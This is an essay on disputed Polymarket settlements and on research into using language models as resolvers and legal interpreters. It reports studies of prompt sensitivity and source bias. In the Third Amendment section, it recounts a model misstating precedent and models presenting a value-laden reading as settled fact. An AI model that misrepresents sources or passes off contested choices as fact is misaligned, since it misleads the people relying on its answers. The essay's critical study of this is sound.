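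A more recent dispute concerns the bitcoin wallets of Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's unidentified inventor. The contract covers activity in wallets that Arkham, a company that labels blockchain accounts, identifies as Satoshi's. Nobody has to prove who Satoshi is, because the contract's writer accepted Arkham's opinion in advance. Traders still disputed the outcome. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) reported in early December 2026 that they had challenged two proposals to resolve it as Yes and that the market had gone to final review.

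### When two sources disagree in Venezuela

The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner of Venezuela's presidential election in July 2024, but the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. Traders had put more than $6 million into a market on the winner, and its rule mentioned both official information and a consensus of credible reporting. UMA's voters settled it for the opposition candidate, Edmundo González. Hall quotes complaints that traders had "their money stolen" and that the system was "judge, jury, and executioner".

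Anyone could report that the authorities had named Maduro the winner and that much of the press did not believe them. But the voters resolving the market had to choose which source should prevail, and that depended partly on what it means to win an election. A government announcement is only evidence, and perhaps bad evidence, if the winner is the candidate who received the most votes, but it is close to being the event itself if the winner is whoever the electoral authority declares elected. A contract's writer could have ranked the sources beforehand, though putting the official result first would have meant agreeing to pay out on it even if the election was stolen.

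### Zelensky's suit

Volodymyr Zelensky had made a point of wearing military-style clothes during the war with Russia, even on formal occasions. In February 2025, a reporter from a conservative cable network scolded him at a meeting with Trump for not wearing a suit, and people started to speculate about when he would. On May 22, a Polymarket contract opened that would settle as Yes if photographs or video showed him in a suit between that day and June 30, according to a consensus of credible reporting.

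In May, Zelensky wore a similar outfit and UMA decided that it was not a suit, which should have served as a warning. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* also dates that decision to May, but a UMA member quoted in DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute* puts it in June.

On June 24, he went to a NATO summit in The Hague in a black jacket, a collared shirt and dark trousers, without a tie. (Gensyn gives the date as July 24, which would have been after the contract's deadline.) The BBC wrote that he had swapped his fatigues for a "black suit", and the New York Post also called it a suit. Somebody proposed resolving the market to Yes, somebody else disputed it, and many UMA members said it was too early to settle. That was debatable, because nothing he wore in the following six days could change whether he had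 worn a suit on June 24. It was too early only if the press had yet to settle on whether the outfit was a suit.

On July 1 there was another Yes, which was also disputed. After nine days of disputes, the market settled as No. Hall and The Defiant both write that it first "resolved" as Yes and later flipped, but under Polymarket's procedure nobody can challenge a final outcome, so the Yes was presumably a proposal.

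The reported sums differ because they were published at different times. DL News reported $14 million early in the dispute, 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* reported more than $160 million a few hours before the final judgment, and The Defiant reported $242 million afterwards. According to The Defiant, more than 57% of the volume came in the last six days, when nothing new Zelensky wore could count and traders could bet only on the ruling. Volume is also not the same as money at risk, because the same contract is counted again each time somebody resells it.

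All the important words in the rule required judgment. DL News found that most outlets covering the summit said Zelensky wore a suit. That is a consensus if a large majority is enough, but it might not be if the outlets must have considered the question, because a headline writer may have used "suit" only to mean that he wasn't in fatigues. As for credibility, an account named Polymarket Intel also posted that he was "in a suit". Protos calls this an official Polymarket account and 404 Media calls it community-run, so even the platform's own view is hard to establish.

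Judging the clothes themselves was no easier. Protos thought the jacket and trousers looked like the same fabric, while Wen and colleagues report that opponents denied they were a matching set. A menswear expert told Wired that the outfit met "the technical definition" but that "most people would not think of that as a suit", a conflict that more photographs would not have resolved.

The two sides also disagreed about which question the voters were supposed to answer. Calvin Hamilton, a UMA community member, argued that voters should ask only whether the media thought Zelensky's outfit was a suit, not whether they thought so themselves. His opponents pointed to the cut of the jacket, the missing tie and the earlier ruling on a similar outfit. If Hamilton was right, these points were irrelevant, since newspapers can describe the same jacket differently in May and in June. If reporting was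 only evidence of what Zelensky wore, the voters could weigh it against the earlier ruling.

Hamilton seems to have the better argument. The writer of the rule left the press to apply a vague word, presumably so that token holders would not have to judge the clothing themselves. On that view, a No is hard to defend without an unusually strict idea of consensus. The market may show voters taking back a decision that the contract had given to the press as much as it shows the problem it is famous for, a word too vague to settle. Some losing traders alleged manipulation, and The Defiant notes that all of UMA's tokens together were worth about $95 million, much less than the volume of this one market. It also says that there was no proof of manipulation, and Lambur denied any.

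Wikipedia's editors have argued about credible sources for much longer than traders have. Their neutrality policy is to give each significant view "due weight", meaning space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, so a view that many people hold but few good sources support may get little space. Reliability depends on a source's reputation for checking facts and on the claim in question. The editors also keep a public list of the sources they argue about most, where they rate the BBC as generally reliable and the New York Post's political coverage as generally unreliable. A market that adopted this list would have had to exclude the Post's headline, one of its two.

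Such a list would make "credible" much easier to apply. Its ratings come from debates among editors, so they would be making the judgment, but they would have made it before anyone bet on a suit. Due weight is harder to adopt. An encyclopedia can report that the BBC called the outfit a suit and that others disagreed, but a market has to pay somebody. Unless the voters choose the rare 50-50 outcome, people who bet on a view with 40% of the weight get nothing.

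### A permanent peace deal with a 60-day clause

A year later, a more serious question divided traders in much the same way. A Polymarket contract would settle as Yes if Washington and Tehran reached a "permanent peace deal" by June 15, 2026. The contract's writer had tried to be precise. The agreement had to state explicitly that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, or otherwise signal clearly that the end was lasting. Temporary agreements did not count.

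On June 14, Trump wrote that the deal was "now complete", and Iran's Supreme National Security Council later confirmed a memorandum of understanding. Traders who had bet on Yes cited these statements, while their opponents cited the memorandum itself, which included a 60-day ceasefire and left Iran's nuclear program and sanctions for later talks. Two days after the deadline, Trump told reporters that if he didn't like the agreement, "we'll go back to shooting at them".

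The reports differ on dates and sums here too. The Block says that the governments announced the memorandum on June 15. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт на платформе* (2026), they signed it on June 14 but held the official signing only on June 17. Because the contract's deadline was June 15, such differences could decide the payout. The Block's figure of $120 million covers only that contract. The $345 million in Bloomberg Tax's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026) covers trading on whether and when there would be a deal, and NEWSru.co.il puts the total at almost $480 million by July. Chepkova's *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* (2026) gives $345 million in the text and $354 million in the headline.

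The voters settled the market as Yes, which had more than 99% of the voting power behind it while the vote was going on. That margin is weaker evidence of agreement among competent readers than it appears. One of the losers calculated that seven large holders controlled more than half of the votes, in a dispute with 565 participants, and NEWSru.co.il reports that at least three wallets had bet on Yes and also voted Yes. The penalty for being in the minority would have drawn in others once they could guess the result. Yes may still have been right, since two governments had said that the fighting was over, and a memorandum can end a war and leave the details for later. But under these conditions, a 99% vote could result from an easy question or from a hard one that everyone expected to go the same way.

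The losers said they would go to court. On July 9, Vigna (2026) reported in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* that a new lawsuit alleges Polymarket's process for finding the truth is open to manipulation.

### A judge that traders can inspect before they bet

In January 2026, Hall responded to disputes like these by proposing that each contract's model, prompt and sources be fixed before trading opens. The contract's creator would record all three on a blockchain, where traders could inspect them and choose not to trade if they disliked them.

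An AI model is a clear improvement on a voter who has a bet on the outcome. Nobody can bribe the model, and an attacker would have to corrupt its sources or its training data well in advance. Hall notes that finance has had similar trouble. Committees of large market participants vote on whether a company or a country has defaulted on its debts, and critics complain of secrecy and conflicts of interest.

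Besides protection from bribery, Hall promises that fixing the model and prompt will leave "no discretionary judgment calls". He later says that the model "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable", because traders who know how it tends to resolve ambiguous cases will take that into account. These remarks are hard to reconcile, because a model that tends to resolve an ambiguous case one way is arbitrating, just as it would be if it always counted drizzle as rain.

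The promise does hold in the narrower sense that nobody would make a fresh decision after seeing the bets. Traders could also test the fixed model on photographs of Zelensky's earlier outfits before betting, which they could not do with UMA's voters. That would be very useful to traders, but less useful to someone who wants to learn about the world from the market's prices. Hall himself complains that prices now mix the chance of the event with guesses about how the resolver will rule. Traders could guess better if the resolver were a model with known tendencies, but the price would still measure the chance that this model will classify the outfit as a suit.

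The fixed model also would not have helped with all four disputes. It would have read the late government website and the edited map just as a person would. Hall concedes that attackers could plant stories in the sources a prompt names, and he recommends naming several independent ones. For Venezuela, the prompt's writer would have had to rank the official result against the press, or let the model do it. Hall also leaves people to decide what to do when a model gives an obviously wrong answer. Letting them change the payout would bring back human discretion after the bets are in, but otherwise the wrong answer would stand.

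A model that chooses among sources also has its own biases. Gensyn warns that models tend to favor the more confident-sounding account. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein gave models web pages that disagreed about contested questions. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page looked to the question and largely ignored things that people care about, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. A page that repeated the words "Zelensky wore a suit" might therefore sway a model more than a careful report. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan et al., 2025) found that models often handled conflicts between retrieved sources badly. Prompting them to reason about the conflict first helped considerably, though many errors remained. Newer models may do better, but the researchers had to define what counts as handling a conflict well before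 they could score it.

The essay's publisher, a16z crypto, has an interest in the matter because it belongs to Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in blockchain companies. Hall also advises such companies. The firm's disclaimer says that the views are his own and that it has not verified information from third parties. Readers can judge his arguments without trusting him, but he gives no figures for the models' accuracy and says only that experiments are under way.

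### How often models agree with UMA

Wen and colleagues asked five models with web search to work out the correct outcome, under Polymarket's rules, of 259 disputed Polymarket markets that had since settled. They instructed the models in the prompt to use only information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered three times, and its most common answer counted.

| Model | Agreed with the final outcome | Gave the same answer all three times |
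| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

All these models are more than a year old, and current ones might score higher, but the results still bear on Hall's requirement of predictability. When asked the same question repeatedly, GPT-4o changed its answer at least once in more than a third of the markets, and Qwen Max in fewer than one in 25. The choice of model also matters. DeepSeek agreed with the final outcome in 232 of the 259 markets and the GPT-4o search preview in 185, so the two must have given different answers in at least 47. In those markets, whoever chose between the two models would have decided the winner, probably without knowing it.

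The study counts an answer as correct if it matches the outcome UMA produced, so 89.58% is a rate of agreement with UMA rather than a rate of accuracy. In the suit market, a model that followed the newspapers and answered Yes would have been marked wrong, because UMA's outcome was No. If large holders had pushed through a false outcome, the models would have scored higher by giving that answer. UMA's founder has not always claimed that its answers are true. After a 2024 vote on whether Donald Trump's son Barron was involved with a digital token, Lambur told DL News that the question was ambiguous and that voters had thought No was the "least bad answer".

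Some of the 259 markets may have been settled without a vote on the outcome. Wen and colleagues included every settled market with at least one dispute, and they describe the typical history as a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and a settlement. Under Polymarket's procedure, a market follows that path when nobody challenges the second proposal. The "ground truth" in such a market would be one person's proposal that nobody thought was worth $750 to dispute.

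The models may also have seen the result, since only the prompt kept them from looking it up and the search engine could still return pages from after the cutoff date. Even a model that obeyed the prompt could have seen the market's price shortly before the decision, which reflected the traders' forecast of it. Wen and colleagues say the models did far better than chance, but they don't report how many of the markets ended in No. If 80% did, a program that always answered No would have beaten both versions of GPT-4o.

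The study shows that some models can predict how UMA will resolve most disputes. This might be useful to a platform that wants the same answers faster and without the conflicts of interest. The study can't show whether the models read the contracts correctly, or whether a correct reading existed.

### Whether clearer contracts would help more

Some people think the contract needs fixing rather than the judge. Gensyn sells settlement by AI, but it argues that the best remedy for ambiguity is more precise language in the contract, and that better judges are for problems such as manipulation. The law firm Steptoe makes a similar case for clear and comprehensive drafting in *It's Not on the House*, after a dispute over a bet on the rapper Cardi B. Kalshi has an AI agent named Harrison for testing the wording of its contracts, according to The Paypers' *Kalshi develops AI agent to test prediction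 market contracts*. Before that, Kalshi's founders recruited debate graduates from Yale to look for holes. Testing drafts may suit a model better than judging disputes, since a false alarm in a draft wastes only a few minutes.

Wen and colleagues report a result that seems to count against this remedy. They gave four models the rules of 549 contracts that traders later disputed and 549 that they didn't, and asked which ones had been disputed. Guessing would score 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, at 57%, but caught only about a third of the disputed contracts, and GPT-4o scored 40%. Wen and colleagues conclude that clear wording isn't decisive, and that disputes come mainly from events, such as conflicting reports and late confirmations.

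That conclusion goes a little too far. A vague contract causes no dispute if events never test the vague part. If Zelensky had worn only T-shirts in June, the word "suit" would have been just as vague, but nobody would have paid $750 to argue about it. The undisputed half of the sample probably contains many contracts like that, which makes the two groups hard to tell apart from their wording alone. The result shows that it is hard to predict which contracts will be disputed, but better wording might still have prevented the disputes that occurred.

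The Iran contract suggests a limit to what drafters can do. Its writer had excluded temporary agreements, but had apparently not imagined a document that both governments would present as the end of the war and that also contained a 60-day ceasefire. In such cases, Polymarket can publish a clarification after trading has begun. Its rules forbid clarifications that change the "fundamental intent" of the question, so somebody at the company has to decide what that intent was.

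A platform can fully automate how it settles bets on some subjects. Polymarket no longer uses UMA for its bets on whether the price of an asset such as bitcoin will rise or fall within a set period. According to its current guide, a program compares the average price at the start with the average price at the end, both taken from the same data feed. The same observations always give the same result, and there is no dispute procedure. Polymarket still had to choose the feed and the length of time to average over, and it decided to count equal prices as a rise.

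## Asking a model what a word ordinarily means

American judges often interpret words like "suit", and most begin with *ordinary meaning*, which is what a legal text would convey to an ordinary speaker of the language. The idea is old, but in the 1990s it became the center of a theory called textualism. Its best-known champion, Justice Antonin Scalia, argued that judges should stop guessing at what legislators intended, because most legislators had never heard of the issue that later reached the court. Textualists say that a judge who asks what the words conveyed to reasonable people is finding the law and leaving the legislature to make it. According to *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), the Supreme Court now applies this theory in virtually every case about a statute.

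Finding out what ordinary speakers think a word means is harder than it sounds. The easiest evidence to get is the judge's own sense of English, but a judge is not a typical speaker. Dictionaries look more objective, but their definitions can be too broad. One of Webster's definitions of "vehicle", a means of carrying or transporting something, would keep baby strollers out of Hart's park. A judge can also choose whichever definition suits the ruling they want. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) describes how a Florida judge struck down the federal mask mandate for public transportation in 2022. The dispute was about whether requiring masks counted as "sanitation". She found two senses in the dictionaries, cleaning something and keeping it clean, and thought only the second could include masks. She then searched a large collection of texts and found that the first sense was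 more common. Other scholars did their own analysis and reached the opposite conclusion.

Lawyers call this kind of search corpus linguistics. It takes time and skill, and someone has to choose which texts to search. It also measures how often people use a word in a certain sense, which doesn't settle whether the word covers a particular case. For example, a hearse is a vehicle, even though people write about cars far more often.

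The most direct way to learn what a word ordinarily means is to ask people. At a Supreme Court hearing, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that the most useful approach might be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. But polls cost money, and the two sides in a lawsuit would probably argue about how to word the questions. With a chatbot, a judge can seemingly run such a poll in seconds, almost for free.

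### Landscaping and physical restraint

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), James Snell and his insurer disagreed about whether his policy covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Judge Newsom asked two chatbots what "landscaping" ordinarily means and whether it includes installing such a trampoline, and both said that it could.

Later that year, he did something similar in *United States v. Deleon*. A robber had pointed a gun at a convenience store cashier, and federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" a victim. Newsom asked three models several times what that phrase ordinarily means. They consistently answered that it requires tangible force, through either bodily contact or a device. This matched the dictionaries and his own intuition, and he concluded that the robber had restrained the cashier psychologically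 but not physically. He still agreed to uphold the sentence, because earlier decisions bound the court.

Newsom pointed out that he had asked what the phrase meant, whereas some scholars had asked models to apply it to the facts and give the result. This is close to Solum's distinction between finding a text's meaning and giving it legal effect. In *Deleon*, though, the distinction made little difference. A robber who touches nobody can't meet a definition that requires tangible force, so whoever supplies the definition has nearly decided the question.

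Newsom had several reasons for taking the models seriously. They learn from an enormous range of writing, from literary novels to gossip magazines and comment threads, so he thought they could predict how ordinary people use words. They take context into account, and anyone can use them. He also thought they were probably harder to manipulate than dictionaries, at least if the judge keeps a record of the research. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) adds that supporters expect models to approximate the majority's reading of a text and to make interpretation cheaper and more consistent. Newsom wanted models to be only one tool among several.

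Waldon and colleagues reject the argument from training data, denying both that the training text reflects how people naturally use language and that developers optimize chatbots to describe that use correctly. A related worry is that a model asked for a definition probably draws on what people have said about the word, in dictionaries, textbooks and online arguments, rather than on how they use it. If so, the agreement between the models and the dictionaries in *Deleon* is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the models probably learned from dictionaries.

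Waldon and colleagues also made small changes to Newsom's questions and got opposite answers. A judge could make such changes by accident, or a lawyer on purpose. But the researchers were trying to reverse the answers and used only two questions, so their experiment can't show how often an accidental change would matter.

### The same question in nine wordings

*Prompt sensitivity* is a change in a model's answer caused by rewording a question without changing its content. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) measured it with 138 short insurance disputes based on real policies. In one of them, a sculptor fills her upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in. The tub cracks, and paint seeps through the floor and damages her walls. Her policy covers damage when water escapes suddenly and unexpectedly from an "internal source", and gives a burst pipe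 as an example.

More than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States had already judged these disputes for an earlier study. About 30 people considered each dispute and answered yes, no or can't decide. Purushothama and colleagues put the same disputes to 15 models, ranging from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to GPT-4. Some were base models, which have learned only to continue a text, and others had also had instruction tuning, which is further training in following requests. Each model got every dispute in nine wordings. For Belinda, the wordings look roughly like this:

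| Question | Answer that means "covered" |
| --- | --- |
| Is Belinda covered, yes or no? | Yes |
| Is Belinda covered, no or yes? | Yes |
| Is Belinda not covered, yes or no? | No |
| Do you agree that "Belinda is covered"? | Yes |
| Do you agree that "Belinda is not covered"? | No |
| Do you disagree that "Belinda is covered"? | No |
| Do you disagree that "Belinda is not covered"? | Yes |
| A. Belinda is covered. B. Belinda is not covered. | A |
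| A. Belinda is not covered. B. Belinda is covered. | B |

Only 9 of the 2,070 pairs of a model and a dispute had the same answer under all nine wordings. Coin tosses would have produced about 8 such pairs (2,070 × 2 ÷ 2⁹).

Some models' answers barely depended on the dispute. On the plain yes-or-no question, three models gave the same answer in all 138 disputes, and three more did so in at least 127. A model that always answered "yes" or "A" would favor coverage under five of the wordings and oppose it under four. One small model from Meta's Llama family split five to four in 129 of the disputes, as it would if it always answered that way.

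GPT-4 did much better than the overall figure suggests. Its answers were unanimous in only 5 disputes, but in another 63 just one of the nine wordings produced a different answer. It contradicted its own majority answer about 18% of the time, compared with about 36% for random guessing. Its probabilities shifted most when it was asked whether it disagrees that Belinda is not covered. Purushothama and colleagues concede that this wording is hard for people too. The human answers they used don't show how consistent people would have been across all nine wordings.

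Awkward wordings explain only part of the disagreement. One of the four wordings that caused the most trouble was an ordinary choice between A and B, and without those four, the answers were still unanimous in only a third of cases.

A model could also be perfectly consistent and still be wrong about ordinary speakers. To test this, the researchers took the probability that a model gave to "covered", subtracted the probability it gave to "not covered", and called the difference Δ. They then fitted a straight line to predict what share of people had said "covered". The best fit came from GPT-4 with the plain yes-or-no question, and it was roughly:

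share of people = 0.57 + 0.26Δ

The line reaches one half at Δ = −0.25, so a No majority was the best guess only when GPT-4 leaned somewhat toward No. With that cut-off, GPT-4 predicted the human majority 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The 83% is a best case because the researchers set the cut-off using the human answers, which a judge with a new question wouldn't have.

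Belinda's dispute was one of the misses. GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, with Δ = 0.85, so the line predicts that about 79% of people would call her covered, but only 17% did. The prompt may be partly responsible. Purushothama and colleagues had added an instruction for the models to consider how ordinary speakers understand "internal source", and a bathtub inside the house surely is one. People presumably said No because paint isn't water, so GPT-4 may have given a reasonable answer to a question about the wrong words.

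All of these models are now old, and apart from GPT-4 they had little training beyond the basic kind. That choice was deliberate, because the simplest models are a good test of Newsom's argument that a vast amount of ordinary text teaches a model what ordinary people mean. But their results are much weaker evidence about the products a judge would use today. The disputes also come only from insurance, and they may have been in some models' training data, since they were public by 2023.

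### What newer models do

Purushothama and colleagues summarize a follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider that collected new human judgments and tested GPT-5. When the model reasoned before answering, rewording the question changed its answers relatively little, but they still matched people's answers poorly. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on the leading models of 2026.

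This result helps separate two problems that *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) distinguishes. There is a reliability gap, meaning that models don't always give consistent answers, and an epistemic gap, meaning that even a consistent answer may be a bad measure of what people think. Reasoning seems to have narrowed the reliability gap much more than the epistemic gap. A model that reasons at length may answer more like a careful lawyer than like someone filling in an online survey, which might make it better at reading contracts in some ways but a worse substitute for a poll.

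Research on related questions suggests that stability now depends a lot on the model. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote legal problems from expert language into the words a calm layperson and a distressed one might use. Of the three frontier models it tested, some were almost unaffected and others changed significantly. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) had six recent models apply written rules to customer support conversations in Korean. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When the same model judged the same case three times, kappa was at least 0.85 for five of the six models. Kappa between models from different companies averaged only 0.71 with the rules in English and 0.55 with the rules in Korean. Asking the models to explain themselves before judging raised these figures to 0.78 and 0.64.

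In 36 of the cases, the customer only hinted at a fact that would trigger an exception to the rule. Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed the literal reading in 78% of its verdicts on these cases when the rules were in Korean and in 65% when they were in English. Translation can change a rule's nuances, so this is a less clean test than swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes". But a company that writes its rules in two languages would probably expect the same verdicts from both.

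### The case for using models anyway

Optimists say a model only needs to be better than the alternatives. Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman made this argument in *Generative Interpretation* (2024), using models to interpret disputed contracts, measure how ambiguous their wording was and fill gaps the parties had left. On their view, a model can make mistakes and still be useful if it is harder to misuse than a judge's existing tools. That seems a fair standard, given how much discretion the Florida judge had with two definitions and a search engine.

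Eric Martínez has compared models with judges more directly. According to Purushothama and colleagues, he used disputes about ordinary meaning from decided American cases and found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople in 78% of them, and in 83% of those where the majority was clear. Martínez concluded that models can match the public's consensus at least as often as the courts did. Purushothama and colleagues accept that his figures fit theirs but think a judge should hesitate to trust something that is wrong a fifth of the time, with no reliable way to tell when. The same complaint applies to judges, who can be confidently wrong about how other people talk. If the error rates are similar, the model's main advantages are that it costs little and that both sides can test it in advance.

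Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams looked for a better question to ask the model. They used a survey in which 2,800 people had said whether buses, bicycles, ambulances and other things were vehicles. After trying different prompts, they settled on asking ChatGPT to estimate how many of those people would call each thing a vehicle, on a seven-point scale from almost none to almost all. The estimates were close enough to the survey results that they found the method promising. Pruss and Allen object that Engel and McAdams already had the right answers and adjusted the question until the model reproduced them. That is a normal way to calibrate an instrument, but a fair test would keep the prompt fixed and then survey people about new words.

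Researchers often check whether a model's ratings rise and fall with people's ratings. Arbel (2025) points out in *The Generative Reasonable Person* that a model could pass this test even if its 4 meant something different from a person's 4, and that policymakers would probably rely on the actual numbers. GPT-4's cut-off of −0.25 in the insurance disputes is an example of the same problem.

The legal scholar Jonathan Choi has published evidence on both sides of this debate. Language models represent words as long lists of numbers, and in 2024 he reported that the closeness of a word's numbers to those for "vehicle" correlated with the survey. He thought the method had considerable promise for answering legal questions objectively. For his 2025 article, *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, he had Claude 3.5 paraphrase each of Arbel and Hoffman's five contract disputes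 2,000 times, where earlier work had used 20 paraphrases. The answers varied greatly across the paraphrases.

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) replies that Choi reports how widely the answers spread, but not how often the verdict flips. If the probability of "covered" ranges from 70% to 95% over 2,000 paraphrases, the verdict is always the same, but if it ranges from 40% to 60%, the verdict depends on the wording. This is a good objection to Choi's evidence, especially since some of his paraphrases changed the wording quite heavily. It doesn't work against Purushothama and colleagues, who counted verdicts and used wordings with the same content. Their models, however, are older than the ones optimists now have in mind.

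### Telling an open question from a settled one

If 95 of 100 ordinary speakers say that installing a trampoline is landscaping, a judge who gives the same answer is reading the word's ordinary meaning. If only 55 say so, the majority's answer is the same, but the judge is choosing between two readings that many competent speakers hold. So a judge needs to know how divided people are as well as what most of them think.

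In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) found that models may hide such divisions. They studied what is legally reasonable, not what words mean. They asked 26 models for 25 quantities, such as how many hours of notice a landlord should give before entering for repairs, and compared the answers with a survey of 500 people. Each model answered 20 times and could not explain its reasoning. About half of the people gave the reasonable amount and the rest gave the ideal one. The models' answers broadly tracked people's but were much more uniform, and the models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule.

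The models' answers also tended to favor governments and companies, and were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated participants. Patel and colleagues call these findings suggestive and want more systematic research. If the same is true of word meanings, a judge who asked a model what a word ordinarily means would get an answer that reflected some speakers' usage more than others'.

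*Generative Gap Filling* argues that courts can measure a model's uncertainty and use it to decide when to be skeptical. But a model's uncertainty is different from the public's disagreement. A model may give the same answer 20 times out of 20 to a question on which people split 60 to 40. Engel and McAdams handle this better by asking the model how many people would agree, so its answer can show that people are divided even when the model's uncertainty is low.

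In *Beyond Words*, Scher (2026) tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could tell when a legal text was ambiguous, using eight cases from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The model disagreed with the court in half of them, which is no better than would be expected from random guessing. But eight cases are very few, the model is old, and judges may be wrong about whether ordinary speakers would find a text clear. The experiment is more useful as a template for a larger study than as a measure of what AI can do. Scher also argues that consulting a chatbot may break the rule against *ex parte* communication, which stops judges from discussing a case without the parties.

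### Whether a perfect poll would decide the case

Suppose researchers solve all of these problems, and a model can predict exactly what share of ordinary speakers would apply a word to a given case. Pruss and Allen grant that a close match with speakers may be possible, but argue that the most important difficulty would remain.

Their best example is *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). A 1964 federal law forbids discriminating against employees because of their sex, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether it protects gay and transgender people. Justice Neil Gorsuch, a textualist, reasoned that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men is punishing something it would accept in a woman, so the man's sex is part of the reason. Justice Samuel Alito, also a textualist, replied that a survey of every American in 1964 would have found hardly anyone who thought the law meant this.

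A perfect poll from 1964 would not have settled the argument between Alito and Gorsuch, because they could have asked for different polls. Alito's poll question is whether the law protects gay employees. Gorsuch might have preferred to ask what "because of" and "sex" meant, and then apply the answers to the facts himself. Newsom had noticed a similar difference between asking for a definition and asking for a result. The public's answers can't determine which question to ask, so somebody has to choose.

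Pruss and Allen also doubt that a poll could discover ordinary meaning. Textualists usually describe it as the understanding of a hypothetical reasonable reader, and some say it need not be the view of any actual person or group. Deciding what a reasonable reader would think involves judging what is reasonable. On this account, the survey results that researchers use to score models are not the right answers either, though they may be good evidence of ordinary meaning. A textualist who defined ordinary meaning as what most speakers think could avoid this objection, but would have to accept the majority's answer even when it rested on a prejudice or a misunderstanding.

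Pruss and Allen's last argument is that a judge who let a public poll decide a case would be failing in her duty to decide, as would a judge who flipped a coin, even though both methods would remove her own biases from the result. The comparison is a little unfair, since a judge can learn something about the words from a poll but not from a coin. If a city defined "vehicle" as whatever most residents call a vehicle, a judge who followed a perfect poll would be reading the rule, just as Ana was reading the dictionary. But few laws define words that way. Judges usually have to decide for themselves how much the majority's usage should count, which is a legal question that a poll can't settle.

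Pruss and Allen would tolerate a model's account of what "vehicle" means as flawed evidence, but would never let the model decide whether a parent with a stroller had broken the rule. Waldon and colleagues suggest another use, in which a judge asks a model for arguments about a word's meaning that everyone has overlooked and then weighs them herself. The model could still influence the result by leaving out a good argument for one side, but that side's lawyers could supply it.

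## Choosing a method of legal interpretation

A judge who decides how much the majority's usage should count is choosing a method of interpretation, and American judges have several respectable ones. Originalists ask what a text conveyed to the public when it became law. Purposivists ask what the law was for. Other judges look first to what earlier courts decided, and living constitutionalists interpret broad phrases such as "cruel and unusual punishments" in light of changing values. When these methods lead to different results, reading the text more carefully won't help, because the judges disagree about how to read it.

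The choice matters most for the US Constitution because it is so hard to amend. An amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so a Supreme Court reading can last for generations. Coan and Surden observe that if amending the Constitution took no effort, the method would hardly matter, since the public could reverse any reading it disliked.

### A governor in the spare room

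The Third Amendment says that in peacetime no soldier may be "quartered in any house, without the consent of the Owner". Coan and Surden asked two leading models of 2024 whether the amendment stops the governor of Colorado from moving into a private house without permission. GPT-4o said it doesn't, because a governor is not a soldier, and added that other laws would probably keep him out. Claude 3 Opus said it does, because the amendment protects homes against any agent of the government.

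Coan and Surden trace the split to the method of interpretation. GPT-4o's answer followed the literal meaning of "soldier", and Claude's followed the amendment's purpose of keeping the government out of people's homes. Neither answer mentioned that another method might give the opposite result. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* calls this "normative smuggling", presenting a value choice as if it were a fact.

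Coan and Surden write in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* (2024), a shorter version of their argument, that neither answer was straightforwardly wrong. That seems too generous to Claude, which asserted that courts had already read "soldier" broadly, rather than arguing that they should. In *Mitchell v. City of Henderson* (2015), a federal court in Nevada had held that a city police officer is not a soldier under the amendment, so Claude's report of the precedents was at best misleading. A judge could still honestly reach Claude's result by reasoning from the amendment's purpose, or GPT-4o's by keeping to the literal meaning of "soldier". But the example shows how easily a mistake about the sources can look like a difference of method. Coan and Surden quote only one answer from each model, so it is hard to say whether either would have answered the same way twice.

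### Two cases and four instructions

Coan and Surden also put two bitterly contested questions to Claude 3 Opus and to ChatGPT, which was running GPT-4. One was whether every ban on elective abortion before viability, the point at which a fetus could survive outside the womb, is unconstitutional. The other was whether the Supreme Court should overrule *Grutter v. Bollinger*, the 2003 decision that let universities consider race in admissions. They asked each question under four instructions. The two models agreed every time, so one set of answers covers both:

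| Method in the instruction | Are all such abortion bans unconstitutional? | Should the Court overrule *Grutter*? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Yes | No |
| Liberal living constitutionalism | Yes | No |
| Originalism, described briefly | No | Yes |
| Originalism, described at length | Yes | Yes |

The last answer is uncertain because Coan and Surden report in their table that both models overruled *Grutter* under the long description, but write in their discussion that the models followed precedent on both questions.

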